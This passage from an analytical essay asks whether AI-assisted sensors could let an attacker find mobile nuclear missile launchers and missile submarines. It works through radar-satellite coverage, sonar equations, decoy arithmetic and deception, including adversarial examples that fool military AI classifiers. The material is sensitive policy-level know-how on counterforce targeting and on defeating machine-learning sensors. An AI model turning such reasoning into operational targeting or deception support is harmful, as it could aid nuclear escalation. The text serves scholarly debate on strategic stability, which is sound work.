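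The Congressional Budget Office's 2007 design for 21 large radar satellites would have avoided both problems. According to Fetter and Sankaran, under the most optimistic assumptions, the system's moving-target mode could have observed relatively fast vehicles between 40 and 67 per cent of the time. Even at 67 per cent, a launcher would be out of view for an average of 20 minutes in every hour. If those minutes came in one block, the launcher could drive 17 kilometres, and the ratio would be back at 17. Tracking a whole force would be harder, because ten launchers in different regions, each independently in view 67 per cent of the time, would all be in view together only about 2 per cent of the time.

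Crews can also choose when to drive. Satellite positions are predictable, so a crew that knows which satellites carry suitable radars can move only during gaps in coverage and hide the rest of the time. The Stanton Foundation proposal estimates that a gap of tens of minutes lets a launcher move tens of kilometres without risk of detection, after which it stays lost for as long as it can hide. Average coverage is therefore misleading, because it assumes the launcher moves at random times.

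### The case that launchers are losing their protection

The best-known argument on the other side is Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), which argues that technological advances are undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for the Belfer Center, Lieber and Press acknowledge that finding concealed mobile forces "remains a major challenge". They argue that hiding is becoming harder because sensors have become better and more varied, and computers deliver the results to commanders faster.

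Press argued in 2023 that drones circling outside a country's airspace for long periods can provide a stream of data instead of occasional snapshots. Ground sensors near a base can pick up the sound and vibration of passing vehicles. He considers the growth in computing power perhaps the most important change, because AI can search all this data for moving and concealed targets and should improve as it trains on more examples.

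The simple circle calculation leaves out what an observer may have learned from watching a missile brigade for years, such as which roads it prefers, how far it usually drives and where it can refuel. If this knowledge reduces the likely hiding places to ten, an old fix on a launcher's position is far more useful than the table suggests. Crews can change their routine in a crisis, but only if they have practised the alternative, which the observer may also have seen.

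Lieber and Press tested their argument by calculating how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous weapons and nuclear stability, their key assumption was that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with long-range drones, would provide enough information to track launchers in real time, even if the crews used concealment and deception.

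The satellites alone would not be enough. At 50 kilometres an hour, a launcher can drive 20 kilometres between passes, which gives a ratio of 25 before adding time for analysis or missile flight. The drones would have to fill the gaps. That is plausible for North Korea, which is narrow, with sea on both sides and South Korea to the south, so aircraft can observe it from outside its borders. It is much less plausible for launchers in Siberia or central China, thousands of kilometres from friendly airspace. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also objects that the main difficulty is finding and tracking all of a country's launchers, not just one.

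Experts have also disagreed about whether sensors or countermeasures would prevail in a long competition. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued that China could thwart American surveillance of its mobile missiles. Green and Long replied that American capabilities in an extended arms race were "far more technically plausible" than Glaser and Fetter had suggested.

### MacDonald's simulated hunt

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, an early technical study, Li (2007) examined whether a proposed American space radar could persistently track China's DF-31 launchers. He doubted that it could if the Chinese military took relatively simple countermeasures. He still did not consider the launchers safe, because the American arsenal was so large. A state with warheads to spare can fire several at a launcher based on a single outdated location.

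In his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek*, the physicist Thomas MacDonald asked how many radar satellites an attacker would need to track mobile launchers well enough to destroy them. He designed several satellite constellations and simulated their orbits. To estimate how often the satellites would detect the launchers, he used the Monte Carlo method, which involves running a simulation many times with random inputs.

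Another part of the model represented how the attacker's uncertainty about the launchers' locations grew between detections. MacDonald then planned attacks by covering the areas where launchers could be with lethal areas, much as in the calculation above. He simulated strikes on two opponents based on real nuclear forces, one a peer of the attacker and the other a weaker state, to find out how many satellites the attacker would need to track launchers well enough.

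The answer was 50 or more, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that several cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat the radars. He concluded that current or future space radars were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles enough to disrupt strategic stability.

The cost estimate is less likely to hold up than the rest of this result. It is consistent with older estimates for large satellites. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that the 21-satellite design would cost $66 billion to $95 billion, including 20 years of operation. Scaled up proportionally, 50 satellites would cost roughly $160 billion to $230 billion. Cheaper launches barely change the total. If each satellite weighed 5 tonnes, launching all 50 would cost about $16 billion at the Space Shuttle's price of $65,000 per kilogram, and less than $400 million at the Falcon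 Heavy's $1,500 per kilogram. SpaceX's Starship might lower the price to $500 per kilogram, but launch is already a tiny part of the total at Falcon Heavy prices.

Using cheaper satellites may save little. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that one of ICEYE's small radar satellites surveys about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the large design. If MacDonald's satellites resembled the large design, matching 50 of them would take about 5,000 small ones, which would cost $25 billion to $50 billion at ICEYE's $5 million to $10 million each. If each lasted five years, the cost over 20 years would be $100 billion to $200 billion.

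Mass production might reduce this cost much further. SpaceX's Starlink communication satellites cost about $250,000 each, compared with about $50 million for the Iridium satellites of the 1990s. If a radar satellite cost $1 million, the 20-year cost in this example would fall to $20 billion, excluding launches and ground stations. It isn't clear that such a small satellite could track slow vehicles, because a short antenna produces a wide beam, which spreads out the echoes from the ground. Still, the price of satellites alone is not a reliable protection for mobile missiles over the next 20 years.

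Military demand for satellites is already growing for other reasons. China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as part of an effort to improve surveillance and targeting, though that total does not show how many could follow a moving lorry. The US Space Development Agency has begun building constellations of small satellites. The United States must also protect its own launchers. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) examines whether the mobile missile launchers of US Army and Marine units could survive Chinese surveillance.

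The countermeasures are the stronger part of MacDonald's argument, because crews could still use jammers, decoys and simple cover even if thousands of satellites left them few gaps in coverage to drive in. When he presented *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* at a 2023 seminar, MacDonald argued that earlier studies had implicitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. He said that simple changes to how crews operate can easily make mobile missiles survivable today. In *The End of MAD?*, his introduction to a set of articles on emerging technologies, Glaser (2025) reached a compatible view, judging American prospects for limiting the damage from nuclear retaliation "poor and declining".

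There are two reasons to be less confident than MacDonald. First, crews may operate badly. A launcher in its garrison is a fixed target, and satellites that can't track it on the road may still detect preparations to leave. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could tempt an attacker to strike before the force disperses. Second, MacDonald modelled only remote sensing. A spy in the missile brigade or malware in its communications network could reveal a hiding place that radar would miss.

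### Hunts in Iraq and Iran

Attackers have hunted mobile missile launchers in Iraq and Iran, though neither country had nuclear missiles. In January 1991, soon after the American-led air campaign began, Iraqi units in the western desert started firing Scud missiles at Israel. According to Breaking Defense, a military news site, the coalition had to divert hundreds of strike sorties from other targets in a "largely fruitless effort" to find the launchers. The search had little success even though coalition aircraft dominated the sky over Iraq.

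Lieber and Press consider this failure outdated evidence because the United States now has drones, better radar satellites and faster data processing. Others doubt that it was ever a good comparison. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts Austin Long and Brendan Green's argument that the intelligence effort and the stakes were very different from those in a hunt for nuclear weapons. A state planning a disarming strike would prepare for years and give the task its best resources.

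CSIS considers Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 a closer example. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence, infiltrating the Iranian military and smuggling attack drones into the country. It claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of the Iranian force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation, but only tens in the next waves.

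These figures measure different things. If Israel destroyed a third of the launchers and the rest kept firing at the same rate, the number of missiles fired would have dropped from 150 to about 100. The reported drop looks steeper, though "tens" is too vague for a precise comparison. Israel also attacked missile storage sites, crews may have stayed hidden because moving had become dangerous, and Iran may have held missiles back for later.

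If a launcher's crew was too afraid to fire, that helped Israel almost as much as destroying the launcher, at least for that day. But a disarming strike that left such launchers intact would be a failure, and even by Israel's own count about 240 remained.

Control of the air also made the Israeli hunt much easier. A conventional bomb has a small lethal radius, so an old location for a moving launcher is almost useless for aiming one. If the radius is 30 metres, for example, a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could after one minute be anywhere in an area about 770 times larger than the area the bomb can destroy. The attacker has to watch the target until impact or guide the weapon onto it, which is easiest with aircraft or drones that can wait overhead. CSIS notes that the United States could not be sure of controlling the air in a war with China, and that US conventional cruise missiles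 lack the range to reach some Chinese missile sites far inland. Air defences and great distances also protect Russia's launchers.

Nuclear weapons would reduce the need for aircraft to loiter nearby, because their larger lethal radius tolerates a delay of several minutes. But long-range missiles take time to arrive, and the area a launcher could have reached grows during the flight. An attacker could avoid this problem by hiding armed drones near the launchers' bases, as Israel did in Iran and Ukraine did at Russian airfields. This doesn't require control of the air, so of the methods used in Iran, it would be the easiest to use against Russia or China. But agents would have to place the drones undetected near a sufficient number of launchers before any of the launchers leave.

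## Detecting missile submarines

The cameras and radars that search for launchers on land can barely detect a missile submarine once it dives. Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. AI matters mostly because it may help navies pick out faint sounds.

### What a submarine gives away

A nuclear submarine's pumps, turbines, gears and propeller all make noise. *Passive sonar* picks up this noise with underwater microphones (hydrophones). *Active sonar* sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. It can find a silent boat, but the pulse can generally be heard from much farther away than the echo, which gives the boat's crew time to turn away.

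Modern submarines are so quiet that they may not hear each other even at very short range. In 2009 the British missile submarine *Vanguard* and its French counterpart *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites the collision as evidence of how hard submarines are to detect.

The other physical traces are weaker or fade faster. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but existing sensors can detect this only within about a kilometre. The hull's electric field fades into natural noise within tens of metres. The wake can spread upwards and slightly alter the surface of the sea, where satellite radar might detect it. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection dropped dramatically if the wind was strong or if the boat was slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are usually both.

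A laser on a satellite could in principle light up a submarine's hull. Stefanick estimates that at least three pulses would have to hit a boat 10 metres wide. With the satellite moving at 7,000 metres per second, the laser would have to fire about 2,000 pulses per second. At one joule per pulse, it would need 2 kilowatts and would still search only a narrow strip of sea. Clouds would block it, and any object of similar size would look like a submarine.

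Reactors also emit antineutrinos, which pass through almost anything. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the old idea of finding submarines this way because detectors have improved greatly in 30 years. But the instruments have to be enormous because antineutrinos also pass through nearly every detector.

A submarine can receive orders without transmitting anything that could reveal its position. Very-low-frequency radio signals penetrate a short way into the sea, where a trailing antenna can pick them up.

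A submarine's departure from base is much harder to hide. Kallenborn points out that the area to search shrinks drastically if someone spots the submarine leaving. During the Cold War, American attack submarines waited near Soviet ports and followed missile submarines out to sea. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the Navy could "do a body count" of the Soviet boats, in port or at sea.

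### The passive sonar equation

Whether a listener hears a submarine depends on how loud it is, how much of the sound is lost on the way, and how noisy the sea is. The passive sonar equation combines these in decibels (dB), a scale on which 10 dB means ten times the power and 6 dB about four times:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

- SL, the *source level*, is the loudness of the submarine, measured as if from 1 metre away.
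- TL, the *transmission loss*, is how much the sound weakens before it reaches the listener.
- NL, the *noise level*, is the background noise from ships, waves and animals.
- AG, the *array gain*, is the improvement from combining many hydrophones to listen in one direction.
- DT, the *detection threshold*, is how strong the signal must be compared with the remaining noise for a detection.
- SE, the *signal excess*, is what is left over. Detection becomes more likely than not when it rises above zero.

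Suppose, for example, that the source level is 120 dB, the noise level 70 dB, the array gain 20 dB and the detection threshold 10 dB. The listener can then detect the sound after it has lost up to 120 − 70 + 20 − 10 = 60 dB. If sound spreads equally in all directions (*spherical spreading*), the loss at *r* metres is 20 log₁₀ *r* dB, so the detection range is 1 kilometre.

AI can lower the detection threshold by separating weak signals from noise. If it lowers the threshold from 10 to 4 dB, the sound can lose 66 dB instead of 60 and still be detected, which doubles the range from 1 to 2 kilometres. The gain is larger if the surface and the seabed trap the sound so that it spreads only sideways (*cylindrical spreading*), because each doubling of distance then weakens the sound by 3 dB instead of 6. If the spreading becomes cylindrical after the first kilometre, the same improvement extends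 the range to 4 kilometres.

Sound in real oceans follows neither rule exactly. Differences in temperature and pressure bend sound, creating zones where a listener hears almost nothing and others, farther away, where the sound is strong again. The seabed absorbs some sound and scatters the rest. Seawater absorbs high frequencies, and this loss grows with distance.

These effects can easily outweigh a 6 dB improvement. Stefanick cites measurements east of Hainan, a Chinese island with a submarine base, in which a small change in direction altered the loss by 20 to 30 dB. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. Shipping has recently raised the noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines operate, by about 10 dB per decade. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming was likely to shorten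 detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

### What better software can do

The simplest way to lower the threshold is to listen for longer, because random noise averages out while a steady signal remains. In the textbook case, lowering it by 6 dB takes about 16 times as long. A listener who needed one minute would then need 16, during which a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour travels 2.4 kilometres. The ocean also distorts the signal from moment to moment, which limits the benefit of listening for longer.

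Machine learning can extract more information from the same underwater recording. A neural network can learn the regular tones of rotating machinery, or the usual local noise, and pick out patterns that simpler methods lose through averaging.

Detection software improves when it finds more submarines at the same false-alarm rate. Simply making it more sensitive also increases false alarms, as it does with image classifiers. A test that reports only the number of submarines detected therefore gives little information about the detection threshold.

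In the most direct assessment of the technology, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) surveyed the methods that appear most often in this debate and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection. He called the advances "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely in the coming decades.

An earlier abstract of *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* specifies that this judgement rests on what algorithms have demonstrated in the unclassified literature. Navies may have better algorithms, but they would have to be far better to change the judgement. Under spherical spreading, detecting a submarine at ten times the range would require detecting a signal 100 times (20 dB) weaker.

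### Watching an ocean and watching a strait

A sensor that detects submarines within a radius *R* covers an area of π*R*². The table shows how many sensors it would take to cover 10 million square kilometres of ocean, about the area of Canada, and to form a line across a strait 250 kilometres wide. The radii are illustrative.

| Detection radius | Sensors for 10 million km² | Sensors across a 250 km strait |
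|---|---|---|
| 5 km | about 127,000 | 25 |
| 10 km | about 32,000 | 13 |
| 50 km | about 1,300 | 3 |

Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of a 6 dB improvement under spherical spreading. The improvement cuts the number of sensors needed by three quarters, but that still leaves 32,000, which is a lot.

The circles that the sensors cover must overlap to leave no gaps, which raises the number needed to about 38,500. If each sensor lasts five years, crews would have to replace about 21 a day across an area the size of Canada. If each produces one false contact a month, the network would produce almost 1,300 a day, compared with perhaps a dozen real submarines.

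Software can discard many false contacts by checking whether a series of them fits the path of a moving submarine. But Stefanick explains that above a certain density of false alarms, which depends on the system, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power, because there are too many plausible ways to connect the contacts.

A single moving hunter has a different problem. Suppose an attack submarine with a detection radius of 10 kilometres searches 1 million square kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour. It sweeps 400 square kilometres an hour and would need 104 days to cover the area once. But its target may move into water that it has already searched. If both move randomly, the probability of detection after a time *t* is

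1 − e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the time for one full sweep. The hunter has a 63 per cent chance after 104 days and needs about 312 days to reach 95 per cent.

Narrow passages are much easier to watch, and Chinese submarines have to use them to reach the open Pacific. One is the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide and lies between the Japanese islands of Miyako and Okinawa. Stefanick reproduces a Chinese naval study's estimates of the range at which American listening equipment could detect Chinese submarines there. A long array on the seabed could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, depending on the method and conditions, and a fast one at 50 to 90 kilometres. An array towed by a ship could detect a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometres.

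These results come from a model of the strait, not a trial, and the Chinese researchers had to estimate how good the American equipment is. The calculations still suggest that a crew can make its submarine much harder to hear by slowing down. At a detection range of 5 kilometres, a complete barrier would need 25 arrays instead of two or three.

If a submarine detected in the strait continues into the open ocean at 9 kilometres an hour and nobody follows it, it could be anywhere in a half-circle of about 73,000 square kilometres after a day, and about 3.6 million square kilometres after a week. An attacker would therefore also have to send an aircraft or another submarine quickly and keep contact until it decided to strike.

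### Will the oceans become transparent?

Some analysts expect sensors and AI to overcome these difficulties. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a report from the Australian National University, looked ahead to the 2050s because submarines that enter service in the 2030s will still be at sea then. It treated submarines as anomalies in the water that many kinds of sensors might reveal together. The article *See-through seas* quotes the report's conclusion that the oceans are "at least likely" to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances.

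A 2025 article in the UK Defence Journal suggested that this might happen sooner, with the oceans becoming as transparent to sensors by the 2030s as radar made the skies. The analogy is weak because, although low-frequency sound can cross hundreds of kilometres of ocean, nobody has publicly shown a reliable way to detect a quiet submarine at such distances.

*Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines* cites an American nuclear policy review that found "no known, near-term credible threats" to the country's missile submarines. This finding is compatible with the Australian forecast, which is about the 2050s. The disagreement is about whether several conditions will all hold by then.

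Cheap sensors are the most plausible option. *Low-cost, high-power mechanical impact transducers for sonar and acoustic through-wall surveillance applications* (2014) proposed an active sonar buoy that might cost about $1,000 and last up to five years. At that price, 38,500 buoys would cost less than $40 million, a fraction of the price of one submarine. But the buoy was a concept, and nothing suggests that it could detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away. Ships to install and replace the buoys would probably cost far more than the buoys. The paper also notes that cheap passive buoys struggle to hear quiet submarines.

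A drone needs long-lasting power to follow a submarine. It uses a lot of energy, while a sensor that lies on the seabed uses little. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises with roughly the cube of its speed. For example, a battery that could power a drone for 30 days at 3 knots would last about 11 hours at 12 knots, even if the drone's sensors used no power. Missile submarines can travel at up to 20 knots.

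The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of underwater drones could one day make missile submarines vulnerable. Some drones can stay at sea for very long periods by drawing energy from temperature differences in the water, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that they are too slow and weak to follow a submarine. A navy could use relays of faster drones instead. Russia's Surrogat-V, a large battery-powered drone, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, enough to follow a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour for about six days. A 70-day patrol would take at least 11 such drones, and each replacement would have to find the submarine before the previous drone ran out of power.

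*Timely communication.* Underwater sensors can't use ordinary radio. They need a cable, a buoy at the surface, or slow acoustic signals that the submarine might also hear. AI lets a sensor analyse its own recordings and send a short contact report instead of hours of sound, but this discards information. Three sensors might each pick up something too faint to report, when a computer with all three recordings could have recognised a submarine. Combining full recordings is the best way to detect very quiet submarines, but it needs the most communication.

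Training a network to detect missile submarines by sound requires good data, but recordings of foreign ones are rare and secret, so university researchers have to rely mostly on the sounds of other vessels. A network that can distinguish a ferry from a tanker may still fail to detect a submarine designed to be quiet. Navies have better recordings, but like secret images of launchers, these probably over-represent the targets that were easiest to detect. A submarine's recorded sound also changes when it gets new propellers or machinery, and it differs from one sea to another.

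To track missile submarines reliably, an attacker would have to overcome countermeasures. Submarines can slow down, turn away from active sonar, or avoid areas with known sensors. Their navies can cut cables, jam sensors and create false contacts. These navies might tolerate a foreign sensor network in peacetime, but in a crisis an attacker would have to assume that parts of it could suddenly stop working.

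China is the country most openly trying to build such a network. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a plan with five layers, from the seabed to space. In an August 2025 exercise near Vladivostok, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks in real time, and Chinese state media said the aim was to leave submarines nowhere to hide. The exercise is evidence that the two navies can exchange data, but not that they can find an American missile submarine that is trying to avoid them.

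pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, offers a different reason to expect change. AI might speed up military research and manufacturing so much in the 2030s that sensors and satellites which are now too expensive become practical. That would weaken any argument based only on cost, including the one about 38,500 buoys. It would not change how sound spreads. The post itself acknowledges that experiments would eventually limit the pace of research, and testing submarine sensors requires ships, submarines and time at sea.

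### Quantum magnetometers

A *quantum magnetometer* measures magnetic fields through their effect on quantum systems, such as the spins of atoms. The Canadian company CAE already makes one for submarine-hunting aircraft and claims a detection range of 1,200 metres.

Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated how much better such sensors could become. At a distance *r*, the strongest field from a submarine is about

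*B* = μ₀*m* / (2π*r*³),

where μ₀ is a physical constant and *m* is the hull's magnetic moment, about 1 million ampere square metres. Because the field falls with the cube of the distance, a sensor that is ten times as sensitive has only about 2.15 times the range. The most sensitive instruments, which hospitals use to measure the magnetic fields of the brain, would detect a submarine from about 10 kilometres.

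Coy treats this as an upper limit because it assumes that the instrument is the only source of noise. For the CAE sensor, whose internal noise is at most about 1 picotesla, the same formula would give a range of nearly 6 kilometres, five times what the manufacturer claims. In an experiment with a very sensitive airborne magnetometer, random variations of about 0.01 nanotesla remained even after noise reduction. A submarine's field would fall to that level at about 2.7 kilometres.

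AI could help remove some of this noise, but even a real range of 10 kilometres would only put magnetic sensors in the second row of the coverage table. Coy estimates that monitoring all the world's oceans would take about 1 million of them. Magnetic sensors are more useful for confirming a sonar contact or guarding a narrow passage.

Chinese sources also claim to have developed a drone-mounted quantum sensor and a method for detecting magnetic traces of a submarine's wake. 19FortyFive's *China Is Now Trying to Use Fancy Quantum Sensors* describes both as emerging tools rather than proven ones.

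### Open oceans and protected seas

The danger from these technologies depends heavily on whose submarine it is. American missile submarines are probably the quietest in the world and can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Their missiles have a range of about 12,000 kilometres, so the submarines can stay far from their targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute takes the spread of Chinese seabed sensors seriously, but he still thinks new sonar alone will not make these submarines easy to find.

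Russian and Chinese boats have a harder time reaching the open ocean undetected, because they leave from ports near American allies and may have to pass foreign sensors. Both countries therefore keep many of them in *bastions*, seas close to home that their ships, aircraft and shore defences can protect. Russia uses the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, among others, and China is believed to use the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea.

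Sources disagree about how noisy China's missile submarines are. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated the Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, which were about as detectable as older American ones. Chinese sources claimed the Jin class was as hard to detect as those American boats. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese boats were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them in a crisis. Russia's newest boats are probably quieter than China's.

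A bastion gives an attacker a smaller area to search. The Yellow Sea covers about 380,000 square kilometres, which by the earlier calculation would take only about 1,200 sensors with a radius of 10 kilometres. But the attacker would have to place them in waters that the Chinese navy watches, and a 10-kilometre radius is optimistic because the sea there is shallow and noisy.

Stefanick argues that new technology will help the defenders of such a sea more than the attackers. The defenders can connect sensors to shore by cable, recharge drones nearby and use active sonar freely, while an attacking submarine has to stay quiet. The longer it searches, the more likely it is to pass one of their sensors. If the defenders would find it at an average rate *a*, and it would find a missile submarine at an average rate *b*, the chance that they find it first is

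*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose the hunter needs an average of 60 days to find a missile submarine, and the defenders need an average of 20 days to find the hunter. The defenders will find the hunter first three times out of four. If they triple the number of sensors and this triples their detection rate, their chance of finding it first rises to 90 per cent.

This argument is persuasive for a hunter that arrives after the submarines have dispersed. It applies less to one that waits outside a port and follows a submarine from the start, which is how the United States tracked Soviet submarines. Stefanick thinks that method has become much less reliable. Russian and Chinese submarines are now quiet enough that the United States is unlikely to regain its Cold War advantage, and both countries can search for submarines waiting outside their ports. The US Navy also had only 50 attack submarines to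 hunt with in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

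## Hiding and deceiving: camouflage, decoys and false data

The calculations about launchers and submarines mostly assume that a hidden force only keeps moving or stays quiet. Real forces also use camouflage, decoys and jammers, and cheap countermeasures of this kind defeated the radar satellites in MacDonald's simulations. AI could improve such countermeasures too, so better software does not automatically favour the side searching.

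### What each method does to the observer's knowledge

| Method | Example with a launcher | What the observer knows or believes |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The crew parks under netting | Sees nothing, and may conclude that nothing is there |
| Decoys | Nine copies stand in the same district | Sees ten objects but cannot tell which is real |
| Jamming | A transmitter drowns out the radar's echoes | Knows that the picture is incomplete |
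| Corrupted data or software | An intruder deletes the launcher from the image | Sees a normal picture and trusts it |

Jamming a radar alerts its operators that something nearby may be worth hiding, and they can send another sensor to look. Corrupted data is more dangerous because it gives them no reason to look again.

*Deception* means causing an observer to hold a false belief, so jamming alone doesn't count. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a think-tank report on lessons from Ukraine, defines it more narrowly as misleading an enemy into actions that help the deceiver. That definition suits a commander who wants the enemy to shell an empty field, but a state hiding nuclear missiles usually wants its rival to do nothing, which makes it hard to notice when the deception has worked.

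An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A pattern on a launcher's roof might hide the launcher from software but not from a person looking at the image.

China's armed forces train for several of these methods under the name "counter-AI warfare". *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed false data into an opponent's systems, and swamp its computers with noise. They also practise spotting deception. In August 2023 a Chinese drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart (Defense One, 2025).

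### How decoys change the odds

Suppose, as an illustration, that one launcher and nine decoys stand in a forest. An observer who cannot tell them apart gives each object a 10 per cent chance of being real. The observer then gets an infrared reading from one object that is ten times likelier to come from a real launcher than from a decoy. Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

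The odds were 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 10, so they become 10 to 9. That is a probability of 10/19, or about 53 per cent. With *n* decoys per launcher and a likelihood ratio of *L*, the probability is

*L* / (*L* + *n*).

| Decoys per launcher | No evidence | Evidence 10 times likelier from a real launcher | Evidence 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 9 | 10% | 53% | 92% |
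| 99 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

With 90 decoys instead of nine, the infrared reading would only bring the probability back to 10 per cent. The hider can therefore cancel a tenfold improvement in evidence by building ten times as many decoys, if it can afford them.

For a disarming strike, the launchers that a test for telling launchers from decoys misses matter more than the decoys it wrongly flags. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the test flags 80 per cent of the launchers and 8 per cent of the decoys, or 80 launchers and 72 decoys. An attacker with one reliable warhead for each of these 152 objects could destroy the 80 flagged launchers, but the other 20 would survive. Attacking every object would take 1,000 warheads instead of the 100 needed without decoys.

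Movement raises these numbers further, because an attacker may need many warheads to cover the area that one launcher could have reached. But an attacker needs only one warhead for a decoy that never moves, and such a decoy becomes easier to identify over time. If a real launcher moves on 30 per cent of nights, the chance that it stays put for ten nights in a row is only 2.8 per cent. When an object stays put that long, the chance that it is real falls from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

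The hider can make its decoys move, or it can move its real launchers less so that they look more like decoys. The second option is cheaper, but a launcher that stays in one place is easier to hit.

### Geist's argument that AI helps the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made the fullest case for deception in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He argues that no computer, however powerful, can be relied on to "lift the fog of war". Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, sets out the argument's two premises in a review of the book, and explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) that they are independent of each other.

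Geist's first premise is that the data may be unreliable. Sensors break, enemies plant false information, and observers don't know what they have failed to consider. An observer therefore needs a theory of which data to discount, and cannot get that theory from more data that is equally unreliable.

The likelihood ratio of 10 in the infrared example was an assumption about how decoys look, which the hider controls. If the decoys are as warm as real launchers, the true ratio is 1 and the reading leaves the probability at 10 per cent. An observer who still assumed a ratio of 10 would put it at 53 per cent, and more infrared readings would increase the error.

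The other premise comes from *computational complexity*, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many different arrangements of forces could have produced the same sensor data. More data rules some of them out but also takes more computing to analyze, and in difficult problems the computing required can grow much faster than the data.

Suppose one satellite image shows 20 similar vehicles and a later image also shows 20. Standard algorithms can find the best match between the two sets without checking all of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings. For three or more images, however, no known method is guaranteed to find the best match quickly in every case, and a planner who has to strike before the launchers move can't wait for an exact answer.

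Geist concludes that AI may do more for deception than for detection. In an earlier article, *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) proposed "fog of war machines", which they describe as automated deception planners. They started from the *generative adversarial network*, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One is trained to produce fakes and the other to spot them, and both improve. The technique is best known for producing photographs of people who don't exist, but they suggest it could also produce convincing sensor signatures of military targets.

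A hider would train such a system on complete data about its own forces, while the observer has only the fragments its sensors have collected. The hider can also add artificial features to its genuine radio traffic, which leaves the observer without clean examples to help it recognise a fake.

Geist and Blumenthal also describe deception that leaves the observer with no belief at all, because neither people nor machines can make sense of the data. A related idea in the book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* is "engineered multistability", creating situations with several reasonable interpretations that the observer can neither confirm nor rule out. Çise Karadeniz's review in *Insight Turkey* praises these concepts but criticises the book for offering no specific recommendations on crisis management or arms control.

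### Does the argument hold?

Lin admires the book but qualifies the argument from complexity in two ways. The hardest cases are intractable in theory, but real battlefields might mostly present easier ones. Commanders may also be able to accept an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing.

Both points are right for many problems, but they are less reassuring when an opponent helps to choose the problem. A hider can try to create the arrangements that software handles worst, such as launchers and decoys that repeatedly cross paths. Geist and Blumenthal note that approximations sometimes give wrong answers, and that a deceiver could exploit this. An approximation guarantee also covers only the solution as a whole, so the software may still have misplaced any particular launcher.

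Still, the complexity premise is the weaker of the two. Tracking software already works by approximation, and a strike planned with it would be more likely to fail from false or incomplete data than from a lack of computing time.

*Several sensors are hard to fool at once.* *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, points out that a printed pattern that fools a camera would not fool a radar or a radio receiver. Combining sensors also strengthens weak evidence. Suppose camera, radar and radio readings are each only three times as likely from a real launcher as from a decoy, and their errors are independent. Together, the three readings are 27 times as likely from a real launcher. If one launcher is hidden among nine decoys, an object that produces all three readings has a 75 per cent chance of being real.

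But the software has to combine the sensors' data properly. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but a hider who could make a rival's software keep reclassifying a launcher might cause the same failure on purpose.

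*Decoys must behave convincingly.* A real launcher travels with support vehicles and guards, generates radio traffic, leaves tracks and needs fuel. Software could help plan the movements of a hundred false convoys, but people would have to carry out many of these movements, and each additional person who knows which convoys are real could reveal this to a spy.

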